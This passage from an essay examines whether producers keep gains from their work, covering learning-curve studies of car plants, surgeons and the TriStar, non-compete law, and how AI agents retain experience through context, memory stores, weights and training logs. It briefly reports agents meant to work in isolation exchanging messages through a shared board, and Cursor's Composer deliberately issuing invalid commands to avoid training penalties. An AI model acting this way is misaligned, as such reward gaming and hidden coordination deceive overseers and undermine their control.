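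### Gains that have to land somewhere

A defender of the opposite view might say that the gains from producing are unavoidable and institutions only determine who receives them. Hume wrote that when a man dies, his goods "must become the property of some body", and the only question is whose. Likewise, if the engineer doesn't get the £4,000, her employer does, and if her name isn't on the repair, the consultancy's is.

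But that gives up the claim that producers must gain. If all the gains can go to someone else, the producer can be left with none, as the institutional view holds. The objection is still useful as a reason to look for whoever did receive the gains. When an AI fixes the dairy's pump, the company that runs it gets the fee. Whoever stores the vibration readings can use them to train a better version, and the owner of the brand gets the plant manager's good opinion. Drexler expected something like this. He thought that even if AI services had no use for resources or self-improvement, the organisations employing them would naturally pursue both eagerly. He also noted that AI systems typically acquire resources by being useful to people. A successful service gets more computers to run on, but its owner buys them and can switch them off.

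Only some gains have to go to someone. Money does, because the dairy keeps the £4,000 if it pays nobody. Gains in skill and reputation can disappear, since nobody learns from readings that nobody keeps, and an anonymous repair may add to no one's reputation. A rule could abolish these gains altogether, but somebody would usually have a reason to break it, since a developer who deletes the readings loses data that could improve the product. In practice, we should expect most of the gains to go to a new owner and some to be lost.

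The new owner may also be much more powerful than the old ones. When ten thousand engineers fix pumps, each earns a modest fee, builds a small reputation and learns a little that the others don't know. If one company's AI does all the repairs and keeps nothing, the company can hold all the fees and readings under a single name. This is closer to Marx's mill than to the dairy, although the workers who lose out here are the engineers who no longer get the jobs.

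It may not be clear that the AI has been left out. Drexler remarked that if new code automatically replaces the old, and it is convenient to count that process as part of the system, it may be natural to call it self-modification. Suppose the company gives the readings to a second AI, which trains the next version of the first. The two systems together have then kept what the copy that fixed the pump found out, although that copy keeps nothing itself.

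## Where learning from work ends up

What people learn at work can also end up outside the person who learned it. After the engineer's two weeks at the dairy, what she learned may be in her head or in the maintenance manual. It is also in the new position of the brackets, which will keep protecting the pump after everyone has forgotten why she moved them. Economists since Arrow have looked for such knowledge in factories and hospitals and have not always found it in the workers.

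### The learning curve

Researchers usually describe learning from production with a short formula:

y = aQ^b

*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple and colleagues, 2013) gives a version in which y is the cost of making a unit, or the hours of labour it takes. Q is the number of units the factory has made so far, a is the cost of the first one, and b is the learning rate, which is negative when costs fall. We can also use y for the number of defects in each unit. Taking logarithms gives ln y = ln a + b ln Q, so the data from a factory that follows the formula form a straight line with slope b on a log-log chart.

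Suppose defects halve each time total output rises tenfold. Then 10^b = 1/2, so b is about −0.30. Doubling total output multiplies defects by 2^−0.30, or about 0.81, a drop of about 19 per cent. If the thousandth car has 40 defects, the ten-thousandth should have 20 and the hundred-thousandth 10. The first halving takes 9,000 cars and the second 90,000. Wright's airframes improved at nearly the same rate, but many products don't. Egelman and colleagues mention a review of more than 200 studies in which learning rates differed widely, even between similar processes.

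The formula includes how many units were made but not who made them, so Q would be the same even if the factory had replaced its whole workforce halfway through. The curve would also look the same whether defects fell because the workers got better at fitting doors or because a manager moved the door bolts closer to the line. To find out how much of the knowledge is in the workers, we would have to replace them and keep everything else the same.

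### A second shift at a car plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2012), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied a car plant that did nearly this when it added a second shift. They had a year's records of nearly 200,000 cars, covering several hundred operations on each car and any defects. The carmaker had just redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line and put the workers into teams that rotated through related tasks, so even experienced staff were building a new car in a new way.

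In mid-August, when regular production began, the cars had about 70 defects each. Eight weeks later they had about 20. (The paper's introduction says defects fell by more than 80 per cent, but a fall from 70 to 20 is about 70 per cent.) The plant's total output grew a hundredfold in those weeks. With b at −0.30, the formula predicts that this growth would halve defects twice, from 70 to between 17 and 18 per car, which is close to the observed 20. By the end of the year the average was about 10.

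Inspectors also examined 15 to 20 randomly chosen finished cars a day in detail, and the fault scores of those cars fell by about 70 per cent too, which suggests that workers had not simply stopped reporting problems. Levitt and colleagues estimated that each defect was associated with about 48 cents of early warranty payments, which implies that the carmaker saved at least $5.4 million on the year's cars.

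The second shift started seven weeks after the first, with workers who were new to the line and had spent one week watching the first shift. They had fewer defects than the first shift from the beginning, and their rate was 5 to 10 per cent lower on average over the year. If only the first shift's workers had held the knowledge, the new workers should have started near 70 defects and improved from there.

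The newcomers' early lead may be slightly overstated. During the three weeks they took to reach the first shift's output, the first shift had roughly 15 per cent more defects than its own curve predicted, perhaps because managers had turned their attention to the newcomers. But this hardly explains why the second shift did not start from scratch.

Two other results suggest that much of the knowledge was outside the workers. First, quality suffered only slightly when workers were absent, whereas it should have suffered badly if the knowledge had been mainly in their heads. A one-standard-deviation rise in absences raised the defect rate by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and Levitt and colleagues estimated that holding absences to a fairly low level all year would have cut defects by about 1 per cent. Second, the same parts of the line gave trouble on both shifts. Nearly two thirds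 of the worst fifth of workstations on the first shift in a given week were also among the worst fifth on the second shift, although different people worked at them. Tools and layout would explain that, but so would a bad batch of parts.

The plant collected its workers' knowledge on whiteboards, where each team noted problems with the process. About every two weeks, managers fixed whatever they could at reasonable cost. If a worker wrote that a clip was hard to reach, managers might move it, and the next person at that station, on either shift, would never know there had been a problem. In the version published in 2013, Levitt and colleagues concluded that the workers had been important in passing the knowledge on but had not retained most of it.

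The evidence doesn't fully support this last conclusion. The second shift's success shows that the plant could do without the first shift's memories, but it doesn't show that the first shift had lost them. The worker who reported the clip still knows about it, though the knowledge is now useless to her at that plant. She may also have become better at noticing such things, which could help her anywhere. The absence figures have a similar weakness. They measure how much the plant needed a particular person that day, and she might have been skilled but easy to replace, because team members rotated through one another's tasks and could cover for her.

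Levitt and colleagues also considered whether the first shift had taught the second everything it knew during that one week of observation. They thought this unlikely because the knowledge had taken much longer to build up, and because perfect teaching should have made the second shift as good as the first, not better. Still, the second shift probably learned something from a week of watching.

When the plant introduced new versions of the car, it had to learn again. The second version started with far more defects than the first had by then and took four weeks to catch up. The third never caught up, and over the last 12 weeks of the year it had about 16 defects per car, while the other two had about 8. Some of what the workers and the plant had learned was therefore specific in an even narrower sense than Becker's, because it did not fully carry over to a similar car built by the same workers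 in the same plant.

None of the records cover workers after they leave the plant. A worker who left in the spring for another carmaker might have been much better at the new job than she would have been a year earlier, or no better at all.

### Heart surgeons at more than one hospital

We might expect surgeons to take more of their skill from one workplace to another than assembly workers do, since so much seems to depend on one person's hands. Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, tested this with records of every coronary bypass in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a bypass, the surgeon uses a piece of vein or artery from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. Most of the surgeons were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30 per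 cent of them operated at two or more hospitals. The nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually worked for just one.

This arrangement avoids a problem with comparing people before and after they change jobs. If a surgeon moves in June and has improved by December, the improvement might come from the new hospital or from six more months of practice. A surgeon who operates at one hospital on Monday and another on Thursday has the same overall experience at both.

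Huckman and Pisano studied how a patient's risk of dying in hospital varied with the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter. They counted operations at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere, and adjusted for how ill the patient was and for the earlier results of both surgeon and hospital. The typical risk was 1.8 per cent, and it was about a third of a percentage point lower when the surgeon had done about 18 more operations at the same hospital. Operations at other hospitals made almost no difference.

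In 1995, one surgeon in Huckman and Pisano's data, Doctor D, did 143 bypasses at one hospital and 74 at another. His patients' death rate, adjusted for how ill they were, was 0.7 per cent at the first and 3.6 per cent at the second. These rates are based on only six deaths, one at the first hospital and five at the second. Huckman and Pisano chose him because the contrast was so stark, so his case illustrates their finding but adds little evidence for it.

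They offered two explanations. The first is familiarity. A surgeon who regularly operates with the same team learns where things are and how the others work, and a practised team can operate with very little talking. The second is influence. Bypasses bring in a lot of money, so a surgeon who does many of them at one hospital may be able to insist on its best anaesthetist.

If familiarity is the explanation, the surgeon has learned things specific to that hospital. Some of the learning belongs to the nurses, who have learned how she works and stay when she leaves. If influence is the explanation, her extra operations have given her standing with the hospital's managers, who then give her better colleagues, but the operations may have taught her nothing.

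To separate the two, Huckman and Pisano measured influence by the surgeon's share of all bypasses at the hospital. A larger share was associated with fewer deaths, but the result was significant only at the 13 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent. The number of operations at the same hospital still mattered after they allowed for this share, which favours familiarity. But the two measures tend to rise together, and including both made the difference between operations at the same hospital and operations elsewhere less certain.

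A surgeon who operates at a second hospital can still do a bypass, which almost nobody else in the building can. She learned that over many years of training, and Huckman and Pisano treated it as part of her general quality. Only the extra benefit of last quarter's practice did not carry over. Even this is uncertain, since few surgeons did many operations elsewhere, and the data would also have fitted a benefit half as large as the one at the same hospital.

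Ramanarayanan (2006), in *Does Practice make Perfect?*, studied Florida's bypass records for 1994 to 2003 and reached the opposite conclusion. Good surgeons may attract more patients, which would make practice look more useful than it is. So he looked at what happened when a surgeon left a hospital, for example by retiring, and the remaining surgeons took over the patients. Each extra operation lowered the death rate among their patients by 0.03 percentage points, or nearly 1 per cent. The benefit was the same at every hospital where they operated.

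Ramanarayanan dealt more directly with the problem that good surgeons attract patients, whereas Huckman and Pisano used past results to adjust for differences in quality. But his method assumes that a colleague's departure changes only how many patients a surgeon treats, and a retiring surgeon's patients may be easier or harder to treat than average. The two states may also differ in how hospitals staff their operating rooms. Together, the studies do not establish how much of the benefit of recent practice a surgeon keeps when she operates at another hospital.

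There is better evidence that individual doctors do learn. *Learning-by-Doing and Productivity Growth among High-Skilled Workers* (Lundborg, James and colleagues, 2021) studies Swedish heart-attack patients, who reach their doctors nearly at random. The doctors' skill and judgement improved over their first 1,000 treatments, but patients' health improved only over the first 150, or about a year's work. A doctor can therefore keep gaining skill long after further gains stop having a measurable benefit for her patients. The reverse happens in a dull job that stays useful after the worker has stopped learning.

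### What happens when the work stops

Skill can also fade once the work stops. The best-known evidence comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an aircraft Lockheed built 250 of between 1970 and 1984. The first 112 followed a normal learning curve, and the 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours per aircraft then began to rise, and were still rising when orders picked up again in the late 1970s.

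Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained the rise by letting experience wear out. In his model, a firm's experience at the start of a month is

E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t−1)

where q is the number of planes it built the month before and δ is the share of its earlier experience that survives each month. He estimated δ at about 0.96. Over twelve months that leaves 0.96^12, or 61 per cent. A factory with 100 planes' worth of experience that built nothing for a year would restart with 61. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cut labour by 35 to 40 per cent, so the next plane would need around 40 per cent more labour than if the factory had kept everything.

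From 1978, Lockheed also built a version with a shorter fuselage, which added to the trouble because only about 70 per cent of the experience with the older versions carried over to it. Neither a strike in 1977 nor the cost of changing the rate of production explained the pattern.

Benkard thought Lockheed's experience was mainly in its workers, because building airliners takes a great deal of skilled labour and each assembly can take weeks. When orders fell, Lockheed laid people off, and when orders recovered, it often couldn't get them back. The union contract made the loss of experience worse by giving senior workers a right to better jobs that came open and letting them displace junior workers in a layoff. One opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn.

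So the firm could lose skill even if nobody in it forgot anything. When Lockheed laid off a riveter in 1976, it lost her skill, but she may have kept it for years, whether or not anyone else wanted it. Benkard's data can't separate what workers forgot from what Lockheed lost when they left. *Does experience matter?*, a study of patients with sepsis between 2010 and 2016, offers a similar explanation for intensive-care units, which it describes as losing the benefit of accumulated experience when doctors and nurses leave.

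The findings from TriStar production and the car plant are thus nearly opposite. The car plant could bring in a new shift without starting again, but Lockheed could not easily replace the people it had lost. The work itself probably explains part of the difference. A carmaker can build a lesson into a tool that workers use two thousand times a week, while a TriStar worker might do some tasks only a few times a year. Management matters too, because Lockheed avoided changing its process once production had begun, while the car plant's managers kept changing theirs. Not every firm forgets what it has learned. Egelman and colleagues found no sign of forgetting in ten years of records from a high-technology hardware factory.

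Individual people forget too, though they seem to recover quickly. The United States military deploys its doctors more or less at random, and many return after months away from their usual patients. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, found that readmissions rose by 48 per cent in the first two months after a surgeon came back. The surgeon's performance returned to normal within six months. Obstetricians performed more caesareans for up to nine months, which the researchers took to mean that the break had changed the doctors' judgement as well as their technique.

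*Surgery and technical skill decay* (De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 41 articles and found that operating technique suffers most from a break, especially speed and accuracy. People who were more skilled beforehand tend to lose less. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners who returned after a year were slower and made more mistakes. On an immediate second attempt they regained their old speed, but their accuracy and the quality of their work had not fully recovered. A single test on their return would have missed most of the speed they still had. If someone can relearn a skill in an afternoon, we should count much of it as a retained gain.

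The most extreme estimate comes from Huesch (2009), *Learning by Doing, Scale Effects, or Neither?*, which followed 57 Florida heart surgeons who had recently finished their training and 19,978 of their bypass patients between 1998 and 2006. His model implied that nearly all of a surgeon's earlier experience had worn off by the next quarter. But he also found no significant effect of experience on deaths. If practice makes no measurable difference, it is hard to distinguish a surgeon who has forgotten everything from one who had nothing left to learn, so the estimate probably doesn't show that new surgeons lose their skills within three months.

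### What an employee may take with her

Even a skill that survives may be worth little if the law forbids its owner to use it. English and American courts broadly allow a departing employee to take her general skill and knowledge with her, including what she learned at the employer's expense. The employer can still protect its trade secrets, meaning valuable information that it has taken care to keep from others.

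In clear cases this works well. If the engineer saw the dairy's secret process for making yoghurt while she was fixing the pump, she couldn't sell it to a competitor. She can use her method of measuring vibration at any plant that will hire her. But much of what people learn falls between these cases. Suppose she also discovered that the dairy had tried three cheaper pumps, all of which failed within a year. She didn't set out to learn this, and it may not be written down anywhere. Yet a rival dairy would save money if she steered it away from those pumps, and she could hardly give honest advice without doing so.

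The law also can't make people hand back what they know. A court can order a former employee to return a notebook, but it can only forbid her to use or reveal the secrets she remembers from it, and somebody then has to find out whether she has. Employers who doubt they would find out have a reason to ask for something easier to check.

A non-compete clause is easier to check, because anyone can see where a former employee works. It bars her from joining or starting a rival business for some period after she leaves, whether or not she would use any secrets there. Employers argue that without such clauses they would be training their competitors' staff. But the clause also stops the employee from using her general skill where it is worth most, which weakens her bargaining position while she is still in the job.

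A non-compete may also reduce a worker's skill. The military surgeons performed worse for a few months after a break from their usual work, and an engineer who has to spend a year selling kitchens may also come back slower.

American law on non-compete clauses varies widely by state, so two engineers who learn the same thing at work may have very different freedom to use it when they leave. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule that would have banned nearly all of these clauses. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. That left the question mainly to the states. California has long refused to enforce most non-competes, while Florida passed a law in 2025 that lets employers hold some highly paid staff to them for up to four years.

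### Following people to their next job

To find out what workers keep when they change jobs, researchers would need to measure the same people's performance after they move. The car-plant records don't cover work done elsewhere, and the surgeons in Pennsylvania were dividing their time between hospitals, not leaving one for another. Comparing a worker's results before and after a move is not enough because, as Huckman and Pisano pointed out, she has also had more practice by then. People who change jobs may also differ from those who stay, since some leave because a rival has noticed their skill and others because their manager thinks they perform poorly.

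A plant closure would make a better test, because everyone has to leave. Researchers could follow the workers to their new employers and compare those who had spent many years on the line with those who had just started, matched by age and schooling. They would need to record defects for several months from the first day, since someone who starts badly but improves quickly has probably kept some of what they learned. They would also need to separate workers who went to similar plants from those who went into different trades. If the experienced workers did no better than the beginners even in similar plants, most of what they had learned would have been lost with the old plant.

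## Whether an AI without memory still learns from its work

To find out what workers keep when a job ends, researchers might have to wait for a plant to close. With an AI, they can run the same model twice on the same tasks, once with a record of its earlier work and once without, because an AI system stores its experience in separate places that people can copy or erase independently.

### Four places to keep experience

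Suppose the dairy gives the problem of its shaking pump to an AI agent, a language model that can read files and run commands. The agent's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers its developer sets in training, and on the text in front of it. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that experience can affect a given model's later behaviour only through one or the other. Experience can therefore be held in four places: the text in front of the model, text stored for later, the current weights, and material stored for later training.

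During a session, the agent works from a text that holds the dairy's request, every file the agent has opened and the result of every command. When the agent finds in the vibration readings that the shaking peaks at the pump's running speed, that finding is added to the text and influences each later step. The agent forgets it if the next job starts with an empty text, and whoever runs the agent decides whether that happens. The agent may also forget parts of a long session before it ends, because the text has a maximum length and its oldest parts may have to be dropped or replaced with a summary.

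A memory store is a file or database outside the model that later sessions can read. At the end of a job, the system might save a note that the pipes resonated and that moving two brackets fixed the problem. When another pump shakes, the system finds the note and adds it to the new session's text. The model itself hasn't changed, just as a locum doctor's training doesn't change when she reads a patient's file. To make the system forget, whoever controls the store, who may not be the agent, has to delete the note and any copies. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes a set-up in which the weights stay fixed and each task starts a fresh session. The agent can read the store but can't add, change or delete notes.

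The developer can also change the weights by training the model further on the results of its work. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the text and applies every time the model runs. But it is hard to remove, because no single number in the weights stands for "check the brackets first". The developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the lesson, but that also removes everything else the model has learned since. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original model, so deleting the adapter would restore the original.

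Finally, the company that runs the model may keep logs of its sessions, with some sign of whether each one went well, and use them to train a successor. The logs have no effect on the successor until it is trained on them, so the company can prevent it from learning from a session by deleting that session's log or leaving it out of the training data. The company has to do this before training, because deleting a log afterward doesn't change the trained model.

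Research on learning during use mostly focuses on the weights and the memory store. *AgentStream* (2026) divides the field similarly, into methods that adjust the weights and methods that build up reusable experience across tasks.

### A worker that ends as it began

An agent with fixed weights and no memory store is the same at the end of a session as it was at the start. It may have known a great deal about pumps beforehand, but the job added nothing to that knowledge. If the dairy opens a new session and describes the same pump, the agent will start again from the same point. Its answer may differ a little, but only because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

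Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call such a system stateless and define it by what its response can depend on:

stateless: response = π(x_t)

stateful: response = π(x_t, H_{t−1})

Here π is the system's way of responding, x_t is the current task, and H_{t−1} is the history of earlier tasks and how well the system did on them. Since the history doesn't appear in the first line, a stateless system cannot improve from one task to the next.

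No human worker can do this, but one such system is enough to disprove the claim that the work always causes a gain in skill. It is a fair counterexample even if people built it to be an exception, because stateless systems can be useful. In one of the experiments below, an agent with no memory fixed 54 per cent of a set of faults that users had reported in real software.

The agent still learns during the session. Mirtaheri and colleagues describe a stateless agent that had to repair a database query meant to count a bank's loans by type of card. The agent ran its revised query and found 16 loans for gold cards and 154 for the rest. A new session would have to run the query again to get this information. Like the engineer, the agent can't avoid gaining this much, but it isn't a retained gain, because the agent loses the information when the session closes.

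How much the agent can learn in this way depends on how long the session lasts. Asawa and colleagues ran two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, through each series of tasks in a single continuous conversation, and one series contained 90 tasks. An agent with no memory store could therefore build up a lot of experience if its operator never ended the session. A rule that an AI must not remember its work forbids very little unless it defines when a session ends.

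The product can also record what an AI learned while making it. An AI that repairs a program may leave a comment explaining the fault and a test that detects it if it returns, and the next session to open the program will read both. The dairy's agent might write a maintenance report, which next month's session would read just as a new contractor would. The car plant's whiteboards served a similar purpose when the second shift arrived. The dairy could prevent this only by hiding its maintenance report, which it paid for and its staff need. But the report belongs to the dairy, and the agent benefits from it only when the dairy gives it access, so the report is more like the engineer's site pass than her skill.

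Agents may also pass on what they learn through unplanned channels. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged messages through a shared board.

### The price of forgetting

An agent that forgets may do worse work. Several groups have measured the difference by giving the same model a series of tasks with and without memory.

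In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on shopping sites, forums and other websites, and on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults mentioned above. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the system wrote down a few short lessons. Before the next task, it looked up the most relevant lessons and added them to the agent's instructions. When the researchers checked the judge on shopping tasks, it was right only 72.7 per cent of the time, but agents did about equally well with simulated judges of between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy. Agents succeeded on 49.7 per cent of the shopping tasks when they had lessons from both successes and failures, compared with 46.5 per cent when they had lessons from successes alone.

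Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, had the system keep one growing list of advice, which they called a playbook. They used the same model in three roles: to do the task, to work out what had gone right or wrong, and to turn this into new playbook entries. Their main test was AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps such as email. The playbook started empty, and the researchers scored each task before the system learned from it.

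Mirtaheri and colleagues used a much smaller model and left transcripts of its earlier successes in the working text. They chose 109 tasks from four environments: faults in a single programming library, file-handling chores, measurements in a simulated laboratory and broken queries to a financial database. They scored the agent's first attempts at each task, then let it practise that task further before it moved on to the next.

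| Experiment | Model | Score without memory | Score with memory | Share lost by forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, websites | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 48.8 | 17% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, websites | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 53.9 | 13% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, websites | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 46.3 | 10% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, software faults | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2 | 38.8 | 12% |
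| Ouyang and colleagues, software faults | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 57.4 | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, everyday apps | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 24% |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues, four environments | Qwen3.5-9B | 28.8 | 49.4 | 42% |

The last column divides the difference between the two scores by the higher one. By this measure, an agent without memory scores between about 5% and 40% lower than it would with memory. It also takes more steps to do the work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agents that Ouyang and colleagues tested needed 30.3 steps per software fault without memory and 27.5 with it.

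The largest loss comes from an experiment whose conditions were unusually favourable to memory. All the tasks in an environment involved the same library or database, so an early discovery was likely to be useful again, and the agent made 16 attempts in each round of practice. Transcripts of earlier successes raised the success rate from 15.6 to 53.2 per cent in the simulated laboratory but, even under these conditions, only from 28.5 to 32.7 per cent on the financial database.

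In the same experiment, rereading transcripts of its old work helped the agent more than changing its weights did. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make the steps in higher-scoring attempts more likely. On its own, it raised the average success rate from 28.8 to 37.0 per cent. With the transcripts as well, the rate reached 51.6 per cent, only about two points more than with the transcripts alone. A developer could therefore have kept the weights fixed with very little loss of performance here, as long as it let the agent reread the transcripts.

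Asawa and colleagues tested larger models on six kinds of work, including forecasting sales, playing poker and answering questions about an unfamiliar database. They reported how much of the possible improvement a system achieved by using its history:

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scored 40 out of 100 without its history and 55 with it would have gained 15 of the 60 points still available, a gain of 25 per cent. The best system tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the working text, had a gain of 25.4 per cent. On three of the six kinds of work, it did about equally well with and without its history.

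Experts had checked each kind of work in those three cases and agreed that a system could improve at it with experience. Forgetting may have made no difference only because the AI was bad at learning from what it had seen. If so, forgetting will hurt performance more as developers build systems that learn better.

Some work can't be done well without a record of the past. In one of the six series, the system had to map all the radio transmitters in a band of frequencies, and some of them stopped transmitting for long periods. A system that saw only the latest scan would miss those transmitters, however capable it was. It would need to remember the earlier scans, although the client could instead attach them to each request.

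### When memory makes the work worse

Memory can also make performance worse. Halfway through the database series, Asawa and colleagues renamed some of the tables and changed some of the formats, so part of what the systems had learned was now wrong. The systems often kept relying on what they had learned early on, even when the feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked a model to label items in financial documents without ever telling it the right answers. Its accuracy was 70.7 per cent with no playbook and 67.3 per cent with one, presumably because it was writing down its own mistakes as advice.

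Experience can also make an agent careless. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' database tasks, agents with transcripts in their working text increasingly submitted answers without first running a query to check them. On the last task of one series, the stateless agent ran a query in all 16 attempts and the agent with transcripts ran none. Both failed every time, so checking made no difference there, though it might on other tasks. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking.

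Some memory systems also lose information by accident. Zhang and colleagues examined an earlier method in which a model rewrote all its notes after every task. At one step the notes contained 18,282 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored without notes. Zhang and colleagues designed the playbook to avoid this by adding and editing entries one at a time.

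Their method did less well when Asawa and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.4. The gain was 8.6 per cent, against 20.1 per cent for the same model with its plain history, and the method cost more than three times as much to run. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but they suggest that how much a system loses by forgetting depends a lot on how it would otherwise have remembered.

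All these experiments compared agents that had a record of their work with agents that had none, but none varied who held the record. The dairy could keep the notes on its pumps and give them to the agent whenever a pump starts to shake. The agent would then do as well on the dairy's hundredth pump as if the notes were its own, but it would have no notes to use at the next client. The read-only store in *Grounding Agent Memory* would suit this arrangement. The dairy would lose only what the agent might have learned from other clients' pumps, so stopping an AI from carrying experience between clients probably reduces its performance less than the table suggests.

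### What developers keep

Developers have been giving AI systems more memory. ChatGPT has two kinds, according to OpenAI's help pages. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, while a separate feature draws on past conversations and updates what it retains over time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own figures for factual recall, which rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026 with the latest version.

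OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete it everywhere it appears, which may include the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, files and connected apps. Turning off saved memory doesn't delete existing memories, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for up to 30 days.

Whether a conversation helps to train later models depends on the customer's settings and contract. OpenAI may train on chats and saved memories if the user leaves the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, but by default it doesn't train on content from business and education customers. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave users of its Claude models a similar choice. The company keeps their data for up to five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they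 don't. It doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. The change did not apply to business plans or the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to Claude.

Anthropic doesn't train on incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training in general, but when someone clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, it stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Some business customers have an agreement that Anthropic will retain none of their data, but they must turn retention on to use certain models. A company can only train on logs it has kept, though it doesn't necessarily train on all of them.

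Suppose the dairy's manager asks Claude about the pump twice, first from a personal account that allows training and then from a business account. Claude does the same work both times, and the pump gets the same repair. Only the first conversation falls under the consumer setting that lets Anthropic train a later Claude on it. Anything a later Claude learns from that conversation is therefore an institutional gain.

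At least one product learns from live use almost continuously. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor updates Composer, its programming model. The company collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, and uses those to adjust all the model's weights. It then tests whether the new version has got worse, and releases it if it passes. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test on real users, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the customer's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

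These improvements are small, though a company that can make several updates a day may not need large ones. Not everything Composer learned was good for the customer. Training originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so when Composer was likely to fail a task, it learned to issue one on purpose to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

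### Whether the next model is the same producer

A Composer session that edits a customer's code keeps nothing when it closes. But five hours later, a new version of Composer may start work with weights that the session helped to shape. If the new version is the same producer as the old one, Composer has gained from its work.

There is a good case for saying that the updated model is the same AI. A customer who uses a product with the same name on Monday and Tuesday would naturally say that it had improved. Each update adjusts the current weights, much as a night's sleep slightly changes a person's brain. Drexler thought it might be natural to call this self-modification. If we counted each update as a new AI, a developer could make any system that learns count as one that never gains anything by giving it a new version number every evening.

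However, the old version doesn't have to disappear. Cursor could keep Monday's weights on one server and run Tuesday's on another. Monday's Composer would work exactly as before, so whatever improved must be something else. The engineer can't stay behind untaught while a better-trained copy of her goes to the next job. Tuesday's version also learned from a huge number of sessions, and hardly any of its lessons came from one customer's code. The logs are like engineers' notebooks, which can make an apprentice a better engineer without improving the people who wrote them.

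Larger updates are harder to classify. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same starting weights, those of Kimi K2.5, an open-source model from another company, Moonshot. The two versions therefore look more like siblings than like one model at two ages. If Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on logs of Composer 2's work, the lessons passed from one model to another.

It seems reasonable to treat a model updated every five hours as one producer that learns slowly, and a model that another company trains on the same logs from different starting weights as a new producer. Composer 2.5 falls somewhere between, and we may have no good reason to insist that it is one or the other. Either way, a model learns from its work only if somebody keeps the logs, turns them into rewards and runs the training. If Cursor stopped doing this, Composer would still write code as well as it does today,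 but it would no longer learn from that work.

The answer also matters less for safety than it might seem. The worry was that a system with a slightly wrong goal might become more powerful. If an update adds skill and leaves the wrong goal in place, the result is a more capable system with the same fault, whether or not we call it the same producer. A company that trains a new model from scratch on the old one's logs may pass on the skill without the goal, but it can't assume so, because the old model's goal may have influenced the logged behavior as much as its skill did.

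## Whether standing and contacts need a name

A company can give one AI another's skill by copying a file, but it can't copy a plant manager's good opinion that way. To gain standing, the engineer needs someone to realise, when she bids for a job in June, that she fixed the pump in May. People usually realise this from her name, but they can find out in other ways, and the name on a piece of work often belongs to somebody who didn't do it.

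### How one result changes a reputation

The economist Bengt Holmström modelled how a worker's results become reputation and then pay. In his career-concerns model, a manager's output in each period is

y = η + a + ε

where η is her ability, a is her effort and ε is luck. Employers see the output but not its three parts, and the manager doesn't know her own ability either. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the algebra and found that Holmström's results stayed qualitatively the same.

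Employers begin by subtracting the effort they expect from her. The remainder, z, is ability plus luck, and they average it with their old estimate of her ability, m:

new estimate = (h × m + k × z) / (h + k)

The weights h and k are precisions, which measure how reliably the old estimate and the new result indicate ability. Suppose employers estimate the engineer's ability at 10 and expect 5 units of effort from her. She produces 19, and they subtract the expected effort to get 14. If they trust the old estimate and the new result equally, they raise their estimate to 12. Competing employers pay what they expect her to produce, so her next wage rises from 15 to 17 if they still expect the same effort. A second result of 14 would raise the estimate only to about 12.7, because the estimate of 12 rests on more evidence than the estimate of 10 did. But if nobody can tell who produced the 19,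 the estimate of her ability stays at 10.

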